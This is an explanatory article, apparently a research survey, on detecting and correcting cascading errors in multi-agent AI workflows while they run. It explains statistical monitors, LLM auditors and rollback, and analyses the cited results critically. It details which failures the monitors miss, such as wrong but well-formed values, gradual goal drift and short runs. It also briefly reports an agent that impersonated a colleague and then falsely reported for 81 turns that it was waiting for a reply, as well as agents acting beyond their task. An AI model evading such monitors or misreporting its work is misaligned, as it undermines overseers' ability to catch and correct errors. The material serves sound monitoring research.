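# Correcting multi-agent AI workflows while they run: monitoring, rollback and reflection against cascading errors

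## Multi-agent workflows and how one error spreads

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It chooses an action, calls a tool such as a search engine or a payment service, reads the result and chooses again. In a multi-agent workflow, several agents share a task and pass their outputs to one another. One agent might pull figures from a company's filings, while a second computes ratios, a third writes the report and a fourth edits it. Each agent tends to treat what it receives as true, so an early mistake can pass through every later stage and appear in the finished result, stated with confidence. A cascading error is one that later steps accept and build on. Online correction tries to stop the cascade while the workflow is still running. It flags the suspect step, then either returns to an earlier state, rewrites the step or makes the agent reconsider it.

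Each model sits inside a harness, the ordinary software that builds the model's input, runs its tools and schedules its steps. A run is one execution of the workflow from start to end, and a step is one turn by one agent, including its output and any tool call and result. The harness normally records the messages, tool calls, tool results and their timing in a trace. An online method works while the run is still going, so it can read only the part of the trace recorded so far, called the prefix.

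In an invented example, a traveller asks for a return flight to a conference for no more than 300 euros. A Planner sets the dates, a Searcher reads fares from an airline's site, a Booker pays and a Writer emails the itinerary. The site returns a fare of 420 euros, but the Searcher misreads it and reports 240. The Booker pays because 240 is under the limit, the airline charges the card 420, and the Writer's email gives the price as 240. Nothing crashes, and the other three agents do reasonable work on the input they have.

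### Fault, error and failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) set out the standard definitions of failure, error and fault in fault-tolerant computing. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the judged or supposed cause of an error.

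In the travel run, the fault is presumably the Searcher's misreading, although the trace shows only that 420 turned into 240, not why. The error is the number 240 in the Searcher's context. Once the Searcher sends its message, its service to the Booker has failed, and that failure is an external fault for the Booker. The Booker's context now holds 240 as an established fact, which is a new error in a second agent, and the payment turns that error into a failure that the traveller can see on a bank statement. Avižienis and colleagues describe the same process for components in general, where one component's failure becomes the next one's fault.

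They also stress that many errors never cause a failure, because the system never uses the faulty part of its state or because something overwrites it. If the Planner had changed the dates before the booking and the Searcher had searched again, the new result would have replaced the 240 before it did any harm.

Some of the older tools work less well with agents. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, note that conventional integrity checks confirm that a stored item is intact, but an item in an agent's memory can be intact and wrong, like the 240. When an agent retries a request, the model writes it afresh, so a payment service may not recognise the second attempt as a duplicate. In one of their cases, an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the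 question to somebody else, and reported for 81 more turns that it was waiting for a reply. The damage came from how these steps connected, since each one alone looks more odd than disastrous.

### The arithmetic of compounding

Suppose a workflow takes thirty steps, each step is right 98% of the time, and one wrong step ruins the run. The chance of a successful run is then $0.98^{30}$, or about 55%. Now suppose a monitor, meaning any component that scores or judges steps during a run, catches 60% of wrong steps, and half of those are successfully repaired. Repairing 30% of wrong steps lowers the effective error rate per step from 2% to 1.4%, which raises the chance of success to $0.986^{30}$, or about 66%. Even a mediocre monitor whose catches lead to a repair only half the time therefore adds about eleven percentage points, provided that it never spoils a correct step.

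*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) solves the formula for the number of steps. A model with step accuracy $p$ can run for about $\ln(s)/\ln(p)$ steps before its success rate falls to $s$. At 98% accuracy, it has even odds of finishing a task of about 34 steps, and at 98.6%, a task of about 49.

All of this assumes that errors are independent, with the same accuracy at every step, and that no run recovers from an error on its own. Sinha and colleagues state these assumptions, but their experiments contradict the first. They gave models a dictionary of words with number values and asked for a running total as each turn named another word. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, yet even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had fallen below 50% task accuracy within 15 turns. The researchers then replaced the models' earlier answers with a chosen share of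 wrong ones. Accuracy at turn 100 dropped as that share rose, which suggests that models make more mistakes when they can see mistakes in their earlier answers. "Thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, did not show this effect, so it may matter less in workflows that use them throughout.

Errors can also coincide across agents. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) contains a proof for a chain of agents with equal and independent error rates. The simple product is exact if no agent can make up for another's mistake, and it overstates the risk if later agents sometimes can. But models from one family share systematic biases, so their errors aren't independent. If the average error rate stays at 2%, clustered mistakes leave more runs error-free. In the extreme case, all the mistakes fall in the same 2% of runs, and the other 98% succeed.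 However, a monitor from the same family as the agents would probably share some of their blind spots, and the 60% catch rate would then be too high.

The evidence most clearly contradicts the assumption of no natural recovery. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,403 errors by agents working in desktop applications and on websites. The agents resolved 725 of them without outside help, including 54.8% of those in the desktop collection and 32.8% of those in the web collection. These were single agents, and fixing a local error did not guarantee finishing the task, but a natural recovery rate of zero is clearly too low. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026) reports lower rates for one narrow kind of mistake. Agents recovered from between 3.3% and 25.9% of malformed tool calls after hardware faults had corrupted the model's output.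 Some noticed that the intended change had not happened, and others compared the call with the tool's specification. Both methods depend on feedback. The Booker gets no feedback about the misread fare before it pays, because 240 is a valid number in the right format.

A more formal-looking statement of compounding appears in Liang, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *COCO*, a paper on a system that monitors agents in parallel and sends faulty steps back for another attempt. For agents with errors $\epsilon_1$ to $\epsilon_n$ it bounds the expected distance between the actual final output $z_n$ and the ideal one $z_n^*$:

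$$\mathbb{E}\lVert z_n - z_n^* \rVert \le \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1+\epsilon_i)$$

The bound allows a deviation of 1 even when every $\epsilon_i$ is zero and no agent makes an error, because the product is then 1. With thirty steps at 0.02 each, it allows about 1.81, and more than half of that is the 1 it allows without any errors. Every factor is also at least 1, so the bound cannot represent an agent that shrinks an error it receives. The bound illustrates the idea of compounding, but because it is an upper limit, it does not show how large the deviation actually gets.

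### What happens to a planted error

To measure how an error spreads, researchers plant one and observe the effect. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Metacognitive Self-Correction for Multi-Agent System via Prototype-Guided Next-Execution Reconstruction* to motivate MASC, their detector of unusual steps. They prompted one randomly chosen agent to mislead the others in three layouts: a chain, a fully connected group and a random network. Accuracy fell in every layout on all three test sets, which covered general knowledge, school mathematics and algebra problems. The largest of the nine drops was 51.9 points, on the algebra set, AQuA, in the random network. An agent told to mislead is a harsher test than an accidental error like the Searcher's, but the results do show how little the other agents resisted being misled.

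The harm from an error depends heavily on where it enters the workflow. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran six workflow layouts on three Qwen models, using questions whose answers combine facts from several documents. A factual error in the input that all the agents share lowered accuracy by 16 to 27 points on average, depending on the model, while the same kind of error in one agent's input lowered it by only about 2 to 4 points. The effect also varied with the layout. On Qwen2.5-14B, the shared error reduced accuracy from 38% to 8% in a mesh of agents, but only from 34% to 28% in a feedback loop.

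In some chains, later agents appear to correct earlier agents' errors. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) split each agent's answer into claims and scored how poorly the evidence supported them. Over chains of three agents, the score fell from 0.422 to 0.272, where lower is better. Successive agents corrected or weakened 54.6% of the claims tracked and amplified 7.3%. Factual accuracy still fell from 0.789 to 0.769, partly because the agents also deleted or wrongly "corrected" some claims.

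Some or all of this improvement may come from LLaMA-3-70B's tendency to write text that scores lower on this measure, rather than from self-repair. GPT-5.3's average score in the study equals the average for the first position, and LLaMA's equals the final score of the three-agent chains, both to six decimal places. It looks as though GPT-5.3 always went first and LLaMA always went third.

Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, found that errors were much more persistent. Their pipeline wrote financial reports using a Researcher, an Analyst, a Writer and a Reviewer, and they altered 346 figures in the Researcher's output. In one illustration, a cost of $63.1 billion becomes $71.2 billion. The Analyst computes an 8.3% rise from it, the Writer attributes the rise to supply chain trouble, and the Reviewer approves the analysis as sound. Without checking, 60.7% of the planted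 errors remained in the final report. The errors also became harder to spot. GPT-4o, judging without the right answers, flagged 72.0% of them in the Researcher's text but 50.9% in the Reviewer's.

These studies use different tasks and measures, so their numbers cannot be compared directly. Differences in what later agents can read probably explain much of the disagreement. When Yu and colleagues planted an error in one agent's input, other agents that read the task directly still had a clean copy. In the chains of Jamshidi and colleagues, each agent saw the original question and all earlier answers. Singh and Pawar's later agents saw only the previous agent's text, with no source documents. The travel workflow resembles Singh and Pawar's setup, since the Booker never sees the airline's page.

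### Correcting a run before it ends

Existing practice is fragmented and mostly deals with such errors afterwards, according to *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how people operate agent systems. Later diagnosis has advantages. The analyst has the whole trace, often knows that the run failed, and can look for the decisive error, which is the earliest wrong step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. A developer can then fix a prompt or tool before the next run.

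None of that recovers the traveller's money. A label naming the responsible agent and step is also an incomplete diagnosis. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang and colleagues list what it omits: where the error entered (often early in the run), which part of the state carried it, whether anything in the trace contradicted it, and which kind of control could have caught it.

An online method has to act on the trace so far, without knowing how the run will end. Duan and colleagues split this task into two steps. First, a detector uses the goal and the partial trace to judge whether an error has occurred. If it detects one, a separate rule decides whether to intervene or wait, because the agent may still fix the error itself.

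A second experiment by Singh and Pawar provides the best argument for acting during the run. Checking only the final report left 58.4% of the planted errors in place, hardly better than no check. Checking at every handoff and passing corrections to the next agent left 16.2%, with most of the reduction coming from the first handoff. However, these checks lowered the reports' average quality rating from 4.44 to 3.93 out of 5, largely because agents often dropped a wrong figure without replacing it with the right one.

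The comparison is somewhat unfair to the final check, which was designed to detect errors but not to get them corrected. In the earlier experiment, a similar number-matching program found 67.1% of the errors in the last agent's text, so a final check that could send the report back might have closed much of the gap. All these checks also had the correct figures to compare against, which a monitor in ordinary use often lacks. A late check that can send work back could be good enough for an unpublished report, but in the flight example it would come after the payment.

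Classical fault tolerance consists of error detection followed by recovery. Online correction of agents expands this into a loop of observing, detecting, deciding, restoring or rewriting, and continuing. In the travel run, the harness observes the Searcher's step and records both the tool result, 420, and the message, 240. A monitor compares them and detects the mismatch. This case is lucky because the trace contains the right answer. The harness then has to decide whether to act, and waiting for the agents to notice the error is risky because the next step spends money. It can roll back by restoring a checkpoint, a state saved before the Searcher's message, and running the step again. Or it can make a local correction by having only the message rewritten, changing 240 to 420. The run then continues: the Booker receives a fare above the traveller's limit and declines to pay, and the Planner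 tries other dates.

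## Detecting unusual steps by comparison with normal runs

A developer who expects misread fares can write a rule that compares every quoted price with the tool result behind it. Most errors are harder to foresee. To catch these, the developer can train a monitor on normal runs, meaning runs without known errors, so that it can flag any step that departs from the pattern. Normal runs are easy to collect because a workflow that usually works keeps producing them.

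Labels for wrong steps are scarce by comparison, because someone has to read a long trace, work out why the run failed and identify the step where it went wrong. Who&When, a benchmark that several research groups use, consists of failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. In *Trajectory Guard*, Advani (2026) used 184 logs from it in which annotators had linked the failure to a particular step. This is enough data to test a detector but very little for training one.

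A wrong step also tends to look normal on its own. Shen and colleagues, who built the MASC detector, converted the steps in Who&When into embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. In the algorithm-generated part of the benchmark, the average wrong step was only 0.25 from the average normal step, while the typical distance among normal steps was 1.45. A detector therefore has to judge each step against the steps before it. For example, "Pay for the ticket" is an ordinary message after somebody has confirmed the fare but a serious mistake before then.

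### How MASC predicts the next step

MASC uses a small sentence encoder to turn the user's query, each agent's role description and each output so far into separate vectors. It joins the role and output vectors of each earlier step, so the history includes which agent was acting. MASC then feeds the query and this history into LLaMA-3.1-8B, a language model whose weights stay frozen. A small trainable layer converts the result into $\hat{x}_t$, a prediction of the vector for step $t$. Once the agent has acted, MASC computes the actual vector $x_t$ and measures its distance from the prediction. The layer is trained on normal steps to keep this distance small, so a large distance suggests that the step does not follow from the history in the usual way.

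Early in a run there is little history to predict from. This matters because many errors in the algorithm-generated part of Who&When fall within the first fifth of the run. Shen and colleagues therefore added a prototype $p$, a learned vector that stands for the centre of normal steps. The anomaly score has a term for each comparison:

$$s(t) = \alpha \lVert \hat{x}_t - x_t \rVert_2^2 + \beta\,(1 - \cos(\hat{x}_t, p))$$

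The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the balance between the two terms. The cosine equals 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. If $s(t)$ exceeds a threshold $\delta$, MASC sends the step to a correction agent before the next agent reads it. Otherwise the output passes through unchanged.

The prototype term compares $p$ with the predicted step, not the actual one. Since the prediction depends only on what came before, the term has the same value whatever the agent does next. It can raise the score after an unusual history, but it can't distinguish a right first step from a wrong one. Shen and colleagues still found that detection got worse without the prototype, especially early in runs. The prototype probably helps early steps mainly through training, where a similar penalty pulls the predictions towards $p$. With little history available, MASC then predicts something close to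 a typical step, and the distance term measures how untypical the actual step is.

MASC may also have relied on error labels here, despite the claim that it needs none. Who&When contains only failed runs, and the researchers trained on 20% of them. Their "normal" data presumably came from the parts of those runs without the labelled error, so they would have needed the labels to select it. A company with many successful runs would not have this problem.

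### Good ranking, poor pinpointing

The main measure of MASC's detection is AUROC, the chance that a monitor scores a random bad step above a random good one. Guessing gives 50%. Without access to the reference answer for each task, MASC reached 77.84% on the hand-crafted part of Who&When and 75.62% on the algorithm-generated part. The best competitor, a classifier trained on labelled steps, reached 72.86% and 67.15%. In the version published in July 2026, Shen and colleagues report a maximum gain of 7.8% instead of 8.47%, and add consistent gains on another benchmark, AgentErrorBench.

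MASC did worse when it had the reference answer, at 69.10% and 69.62%. A detector that measured correctness should do better with the answer, so MASC probably measures how unusual a step is.

MASC's exact-step accuracy, the share of runs in which it picks out the labelled wrong step, was only 20.79% on the hand-crafted part and 21.72% on the algorithm-generated part. AUROC compares the wrong step with one correct step at a time, but to be picked out, the wrong step must outscore every correct one. In a run with one wrong step and 20 correct ones, an AUROC of 77.84% means each correct step has about a 22% chance of outscoring the wrong one. On average, four or five will do so, and MASC misses the error if even one does.

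*ProMAS* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a rival monitor, reports that random guessing is 4.16% accurate on the hand-crafted part and 19.06% accurate on the algorithm-generated part. Guessing is presumably less accurate on the hand-crafted runs because they are far longer. MASC is therefore about five times as accurate as guessing on the hand-crafted runs, but barely better than guessing on the algorithm-generated ones.

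The ranking argument doesn't fully explain that second result. A guessing rate of 19% implies runs of about five steps. If the scores followed bell curves, an AUROC of 75.62% would mean that the erroneous step scored highest in roughly half of such runs, rather than the observed 22%. One possible reason is that the AUROC pools steps from different runs. A monitor could then achieve a good AUROC by giving high scores to certain runs as a whole, without finding the erroneous step in any of them.

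In a harness, MASC's score is more useful for flagging steps to recheck than for choosing a rollback point. The step it picks differs from the labelled error step about four times in five, although rolling back slightly too early would only mean repeating some work.

### Adding up small surprises

MASC scores each step separately, so a run that goes wrong gradually might never produce a single step unusual enough to cross the threshold. It also has to run an eight-billion-parameter model at every step. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) describes a monitor that accumulates evidence across steps and needs much less computation. Scoring a step takes about 0.2 milliseconds, and collecting the data for it takes roughly another 0.7.

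The basic version describes each step with 43 numbers. Thirty-two come from applying a fixed formula, without a language model, to the three-character sequences in the output text. Four summarise how improbable the output's words were under the agent's model. The rest cover the type of action, its duration, the length of the output and whether an error occurred. Later versions add the text of tool results, signs of retries and drifting, and measures of whether a result fits the request. Removing the word probabilities made no difference to AUROC in the four collections where Dubey tried it, which is useful because some model providers withhold them.

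An echo-state network then predicts the next step's numbers. This is a recurrent network, meaning that it carries an internal state $h_t$ from one step to the next, but its internal connections are random and stay fixed:

$$h_t = (1-\rho)h_{t-1} + \rho \tanh(W h_{t-1} + W_{\text{in}} x_t), \qquad \hat{x}_{t+1} = A\,[h_t;\, x_t;\, 1]$$

The constant $\rho$ sets how quickly the old state fades, and $W$ and $W_{\text{in}}$ contain the random connection weights. Only the readout $A$ is trained, using normal runs. Fitting it is a least-squares problem that takes 1.7 seconds, compared with 68 seconds to train a conventional recurrent network.

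When the next step arrives, the monitor divides each prediction error by its usual size on healthy runs, squares it and keeps the largest. The average of this value over several random networks is the surprise score. After standardising it against healthy runs to get $z$, the monitor applies a cumulative sum, a method that the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954:

$$S(t) = \max(0,\; S(t-1) + z(t) - k)$$

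The allowance $k$ is the amount of surprise that the monitor tolerates at each step. Anything above it adds to the sum and anything below drains it, but the sum never falls below zero, so a long quiet stretch earns no credit against later trouble. Suppose that $k$ is 0.5 and the alarm threshold is 2.4:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $z$ | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
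| $z - k$ | −0.3 | −0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| $S$ | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.5 |

The alarm sounds at the sixth step, though no single value is extreme. A detector that judged each step separately could catch this run only with a threshold below 1.3. If the scores of healthy steps were independent and followed a standard normal distribution, a threshold of 1.25 would produce a false alarm about every nine or ten steps, while the cumulative sum in the example would produce one about every 60 steps.

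Dubey's monitor keeps separate sums for the text, the word probabilities and the action data, and uses the largest, because a clear shift in a few numbers could otherwise be hidden by the rest. The alarm threshold is set using healthy runs that were not used for fitting. With a false alarm budget of 5%, the largest sum crosses the threshold at some point in 5% of those runs, not at 5% of steps. In a simulation, a conventional recurrent network using the same sums did better than the echo-state network, so the way the sums are accumulated seems to matter more than the choice of predictor.

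### Which failures the monitor catches

Dubey collected 2,823 runs in 25 sets, using three agent frameworks and models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemini families. In 770 of the runs, the agents used real tools. Most of the failures were planted, which gives a known starting point for each. Across nine sets of live agent runs, the share of failed runs that the main monitor caught depended heavily on the type of failure:

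| Planted failure | Failed runs caught, by set |
|---|---|
| Agent repeats itself in a loop | 48–100% |
| Tool errors follow one another | 17–100%, and at least 55% in seven of nine sets |
| Agent abruptly changes its goal | 66–86% in four of five sets |
| Tool returns malformed data | 5–50% |
| Search returns the wrong document | 0–20% |

The monitor detects changes in behaviour well but often misses bad content, because an agent that receives the wrong document may go on reading, summarising and calling tools at its normal pace. Adding nine features that compare tool results with requests raised detection of content failures from 27% to 58% of 313 runs, without making behavioural failures harder to detect. Every monitor of this kind that Dubey tried still missed a gradual change of goal, even though a cumulative sum is meant to detect small, persistent shifts. The sum may barely grow if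 each step is predictable from the last, because it adds up how surprising the steps are.

The misread fare from the travel example would probably go undetected too. A Searcher that reports 240 euros behaves just like one that reports 420, and Dubey lists wrong but well-formed values among the failures that such telemetry cannot reveal. MASC has a similar problem, because changing one number in a message is unlikely to change its embedding much.

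The monitors did poorly on unplanted failures, though the sample was tiny. Dubey ran 30 tasks with the model's randomness setting turned up and got 11 failures. The monitors ranked these failures below the healthy runs more often than above them, with an AUROC between 0.31 and 0.42. Seven of the 11 were silent aborts, in which the agent stopped without giving an answer. A run that ends early has little time to build up a high sum, which may explain why the ranking was worse than guessing. The monitors caught one of the three runs in which the agent made up a count.

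### How many steps remain after the error

The echo-state monitor's cumulative sum needs time to grow. Dubey compared the monitor with a memoryless detector that measures how far each step lies from the healthy average, allowing for the normal variation in each feature. Over 1,002 runs with planted failures, the echo-state monitor's detection rate was higher by 0.09 when at most three steps followed the error, by 0.14 with four to eight steps, and by 0.40 with nine or more. In one set of short research tasks, a version of the memoryless detector did better, with an AUROC of 0.848 against 0.777.

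Dubey also tested the echo-state monitor on 1,111 healthy and 771 failed runs from AFTraj-2K, a collection of agent runs from another project. Comparing whole runs, the monitor achieved an AUROC of 0.745, but it caught only 4.8% of the failures at a 5% false alarm budget. If its false alarm rate really was 5%, flagging runs at random would have caught about as many failures.

The two figures are compatible because AUROC covers every possible threshold, while an alarm with a 5% budget depends only on the top of the range. Failed runs tended to score higher than ordinary healthy runs, but few scored higher than the most unusual 5% of healthy runs. The monitor also had little time to detect many errors, since 61% of the failed runs ended within three steps of the error's onset, and it caught none of these. Only 53 failures left nine or more steps after onset. The monitor caught 50.9% of those,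 or about 27, which would be most of the roughly 37 it caught in total. The memoryless detector caught 17.0% of the same 53.

So the monitor is best suited to long runs in which an agent keeps going after something has broken, where it can prevent a good deal of wasted work. In the travel workflow, the Booker pays one step after the Searcher's mistake, which leaves the monitor almost no time to gather evidence.

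### A new model needs a new baseline

What counts as normal depends on the model. Dubey calibrated the monitor on healthy runs by Qwen2.5-7B and then applied it to Llama 3.1-8B, with the same tasks, tools and planned failures. The AUROC fell to 0.527, which is close to guessing, and the monitor flagged 75% of healthy runs. Recalibrating on healthy Llama runs raised the AUROC to 0.885, so the Llama failures were detectable, but not by comparison with normal Qwen runs.

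Moving from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to the 3-billion-parameter version also reduced the AUROC to about chance. This case is less clear, because recalibration raised it only to 0.556. Randomness settings can also cause false alarms. In the small test with unplanted failures, the monitors flagged 36% of healthy runs even after Dubey matched the baseline to the higher randomness setting.

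Refitting takes seconds, so most of the work of recalibration is collecting enough runs and checking that they are healthy. A team would have to do this whenever it changed the model, the tools or the settings. The monitor would be unreliable in the meantime, which is probably when the workflow most needs watching.

Dubey's monitor did better on ATBench, a set of runs labelled for safe and unsafe behaviour, where it reached an AUROC of 0.779 and caught 31.1% of the unsafe runs. As before, it detected problems in behaviour better than problems in content. It caught about half of the unsafe runs in which an agent took actions beyond what its task called for, but only 3.8% of those involving inaccurate information.

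### Monitors that use other kinds of training data

Trajectory Guard also learns from normal runs, but it scores a whole sequence of actions at once. Advani trained it on 5,752 good sequences to place each task's vector near the vector of its action sequence and to reconstruct the sequence from a compressed summary. A poor match between the vectors suggests that the plan is wrong for the task, while a poor reconstruction suggests that the plan is badly formed. On test sets in which GPT-5 had inserted one to three unsuitable steps, its F1 score, which accounts for both missed errors and false alarms, was 0.88 to 0.94. Scoring takes 32 milliseconds on a graphics processor.

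Advani also reports that Trajectory Guard flagged 92% of the Who&When logs. All of those logs are failures, so a monitor that flagged everything would score 100%, and the result doesn't measure the false alarm rate. Trajectory Guard's F1 score fell from 0.96 for sequences of two to five steps to 0.87 for those of 11 or more, because its fixed-size summary has to hold more as sequences get longer. Length had the opposite effect on Dubey's design.

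Some monitors also learn from failed runs, and they can do this without step labels if a team knows how each run ended. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trained a recurrent network to read the steps so far and estimate the chance that the run would fail within a chosen number of further steps, called the warning horizon. The alarm threshold was set to allow false alarms on 10% of successful runs. Averaged over warning horizons, the network caught between 56.1% and 93.0% of failures before the final step, depending on the benchmark. The actual false alarm rates were mostly between 7% and 13%.

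Huang and colleagues compared PrefixGuard with three older log monitors that learn only from successful runs. Two of them, DeepLog and LogBERT, caught between 8% and 56% of failures. The third, which uses principal component analysis, caught every failure on three of the four benchmarks, but its first alarm came with an average of 4% to 8% of the run left, compared with 15% to 39% for PrefixGuard.

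Outcome labels explain only part of this lead. PrefixGuard also reads the full record of each step. Another baseline that learned from outcomes was given only tool names and status codes, and it ranked risky prefixes much less accurately. PrefixGuard also had between 4,233 and 24,077 training runs per benchmark, and every task in its test sets had appeared in training. How well it would work on new tasks or agents is unknown, and Dubey's transfer results give some reason to worry.

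PrefixGuard also condenses past runs into a small map of states, so a developer can see where a failed run diverged from a successful one. In one phone-support task, two runs began similarly, but then the successful agent changed the phone's network mode while the other kept repeating repairs with the phone still on 2G. PrefixGuard raised its first alarm at step 13 of 20, during those repairs.

Forecasting an error is harder than detecting one. ProMAS learns which transitions between kinds of step are common in successful and failed runs, predicts the next transition and raises an alarm when the estimated risk jumps. Zhao and colleagues report that it identified the faulty step in 22.97% of Who&When test runs, compared with 21.62% for MASC and 14.36% for guessing. The first two percentages fit 34 and 32 runs out of 148, so the monitors appear to differ by only two runs. ProMAS raised its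 alarm on average 27% of the way through the log, compared with 42% for MASC, but the average appears to include alarms at the wrong step, so ProMAS may not find real errors sooner.

*Leveraging Trajectory Graphs for Pre-Execution Error Diagnosis in Agentic LLM Systems* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Graph Debugger, which works at a more practical moment, after the agent has proposed an action but before the harness executes it. Graph Debugger builds a graph from past runs. Each distinct action is a node, and a link connects two actions that have followed one another and stores an average of what the agent observed in between. The current run becomes an extra node with links to its own actions. A graph neural network, which passes information along these links, then sorts the proposed action into one of six error categories, including repeated actions, illegal actions and actions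 whose preconditions the agent has not met. After a warning, the agent sees the category and proposes an action again.

This approach needs labels for individual steps. The researchers had language models write the labels and a set of rules filter them. Measured against those labels, Graph Debugger's accuracy ranged from 62.19% to 92.75% across four environments and three agent models. Its warnings increased the share of tasks completed by 14.69% on average. A warning at this point could prevent the damage from an action like the Booker's payment, if the mistake resembles one in the training data.

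It is unclear how much of that improvement comes from accurate diagnosis. Zheng and colleagues also tried language models as judges, guided only by instructions. The judges' accuracy never exceeded 49% and was mostly below 12% on travel planning, yet feedback from such a judge still helped the agents in most cases. Part of the gain may come from simply asking an agent to think again.

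## Language-model auditors that judge a run as it unfolds

An auditor is a language model that monitors a run by reading the prefix and judging it. It could detect that 240 is the wrong fare by comparing the airline's result with the Searcher's message. A statistical monitor can detect odd behaviour, but it has little chance of catching this error.

*AgentForesight* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines online auditing, a procedure in which an auditor reads the run so far after every step and answers either "continue" or "alarm". When it raises an alarm, the auditor must also name the agent responsible and the step that went wrong, which can be the current step or an earlier one. In the travel workflow, a good auditor would answer "continue" after the Planner's step and raise an alarm after the Searcher's, before the Booker pays.

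The auditor doesn't know how long the run will last. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) warns that testing a predictor at a fixed fraction of each run, such as halfway, reveals the run's length, because that point can only be identified once the run is over.

Methods for diagnosing failed runs are poorly suited to judging a run as it unfolds, because they are designed to pick out the step that caused the failure, and in a healthy run any step they pick is a false alarm. Zhang and colleagues tested one such method, AgentDebug, on the small model Qwen2.5-7B, letting it read whole runs and adding "safe" as a possible answer. It scored 9.63 on their main measure, compared with 21.05 for the same model with a plain auditing prompt. They attribute the low score to the method's assumption that every run has failed. This can't be the whole explanation,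 because the adapted method flagged none of the failed runs on mathematics tasks, and a method that assumed failure should have flagged nearly all of them.

### Which step was decisive

To train or score an auditor, researchers need to know the right answer for each failed run. AgentForesight uses the decisive error, and defines its position $k^*$ formally:

$$k^* = \min\{k : \exists\, \tilde{t} \in \mathcal{T}_k,\ \exists\, \tilde{\tau} \in \mathcal{R}(\tau_{0:k-1} \oplus \tilde{t}),\ \Omega(\tau_{0:k-1} \oplus \tilde{t} \oplus \tilde{\tau}) = 1\}$$

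Here $\tau_{0:k-1}$ is the run before step $k$, and $\mathcal{T}_k$ is the set of correct steps the agent could have taken at step $k$. $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of continuations the agents could then produce, $\oplus$ joins these parts into one run, and $\Omega$ equals 1 for a successful run. So $k^*$ is the earliest step at which some correct step, followed by some possible continuation, leads to success.

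Taken literally, this definition picks the wrong step in the travel run because it doesn't require the original step to have been wrong. The Planner's opening step was fine, so the "correct" replacement can be the same step. When the run continues from there, the Searcher may read the fare properly this time. A successful continuation therefore exists, so the definition picks the Planner's step. For the same reason, it picks the first agent's step in almost any failed run, provided the agents can sometimes do the task.

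Zhang and colleagues add a condition, stated in words, that no continuation can recover from the error at $k^*$. This condition would rule out the Planner's step but also the Searcher's, because a careful Booker might have checked the fare before paying.

The simplest fix is to consider only steps that were wrong. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) does something similar, using the first critical error that the agent leaves uncorrected. But someone then has to judge which steps were wrong, and the counterfactual was meant to replace that judgement. An early slip that hardly mattered could also still qualify, since the run might succeed by luck after the slip is corrected. It seems better to ask how much a step changed the chance of success.

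Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, measured this for two coding agents, each working alone. For the first, they took 47 failed runs and restarted the agent from many points in each, 331 times per run on average. The share of restarts that succeeded from a given point estimates $V(h_t)$, the chance of success after step $t$. The cost of a step is then the drop it causes:

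$$\Delta_t = V(h_{t-1}) - V(h_t)$$

The decisive step is the one with the largest drop in the estimated chance of success. The researchers also asked four OpenAI models to read the complete runs and mark the first mistake. The estimated chance of success did not fall at 107 of the 162 marked steps, and only seven of the marks matched the decisive step. The figure of 107 is probably too high, because many of the estimates rest on about 16 restarts before and 16 after the step, too few to reveal a small drop. Still, only four of the 95 distinct steps tested showed a drop of 20 points or more.

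The steps that the judges marked were also poor places to restart a run. Abandoning a run at the point chosen from the measurements, and restarting with the remaining steps, raised the expected success rate from 44% to 57%. Restarting at a step that a judge had marked lowered the rate by 3 to 8 points. In many of the runs the chance of success fell over several steps, so there may have been no single decisive error.

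### Building a set of labelled runs

Zhang and colleagues built their own training set, AFTraj-2K, because Who&When contains only failed runs. AFTraj-2K has 1,158 safe and 1,114 failed runs on mathematics, coding and open-ended "agentic" tasks, such as web research and questions that draw on several documents. The agents ran on GPT-5.4-mini.

A run counted as safe only if it ended with the right answer, it contained no tool errors, and GPT-5.4 judged that every turn served its stated goal. This filter keeps the auditor from learning to accept hidden mistakes, but it also excludes many healthy runs in which the agents dealt with a problem.

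The failed runs came from two sources. For the first, the researchers took a successful run, rewrote one step to introduce a fault, such as a calculation error or a skipped check, and kept the result if the run then failed. In one example, a testing agent is told that all tests have passed but reports a bug that doesn't exist. The labels on these runs are fairly trustworthy because the agents had succeeded from the point just before the fault in the original run.

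The second source was natural failures. Five calls to GPT-5.4 proposed candidates for the decisive error, and three more calls checked whether each candidate step existed, contained a substantive error, caused the failure through that error, and was the earliest step to do so. A label was accepted only if at least two of the three checks confirmed all four points. All eight calls went to the same model, so the checks were less independent than checks by a panel of different models. The model did have the correct final answer, which an online auditor never has.

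The researchers injected the fault in all 247 coding failures and in 333 of the 397 mathematics failures, but 322 of the 470 agentic failures arose naturally.

### Training a small auditor

The auditor, AgentForesight-7B, started as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The first stage of training used pairs of prefixes that differ by one step. The right verdict is "continue" for the prefix that stops just before the decisive error, and an alarm naming the step and the agent for the one that includes it. The base model produced several answers to each prefix, and training made the right verdicts more likely relative to the wrong ones. Because only one step differs, the model has to learn what that step changes.

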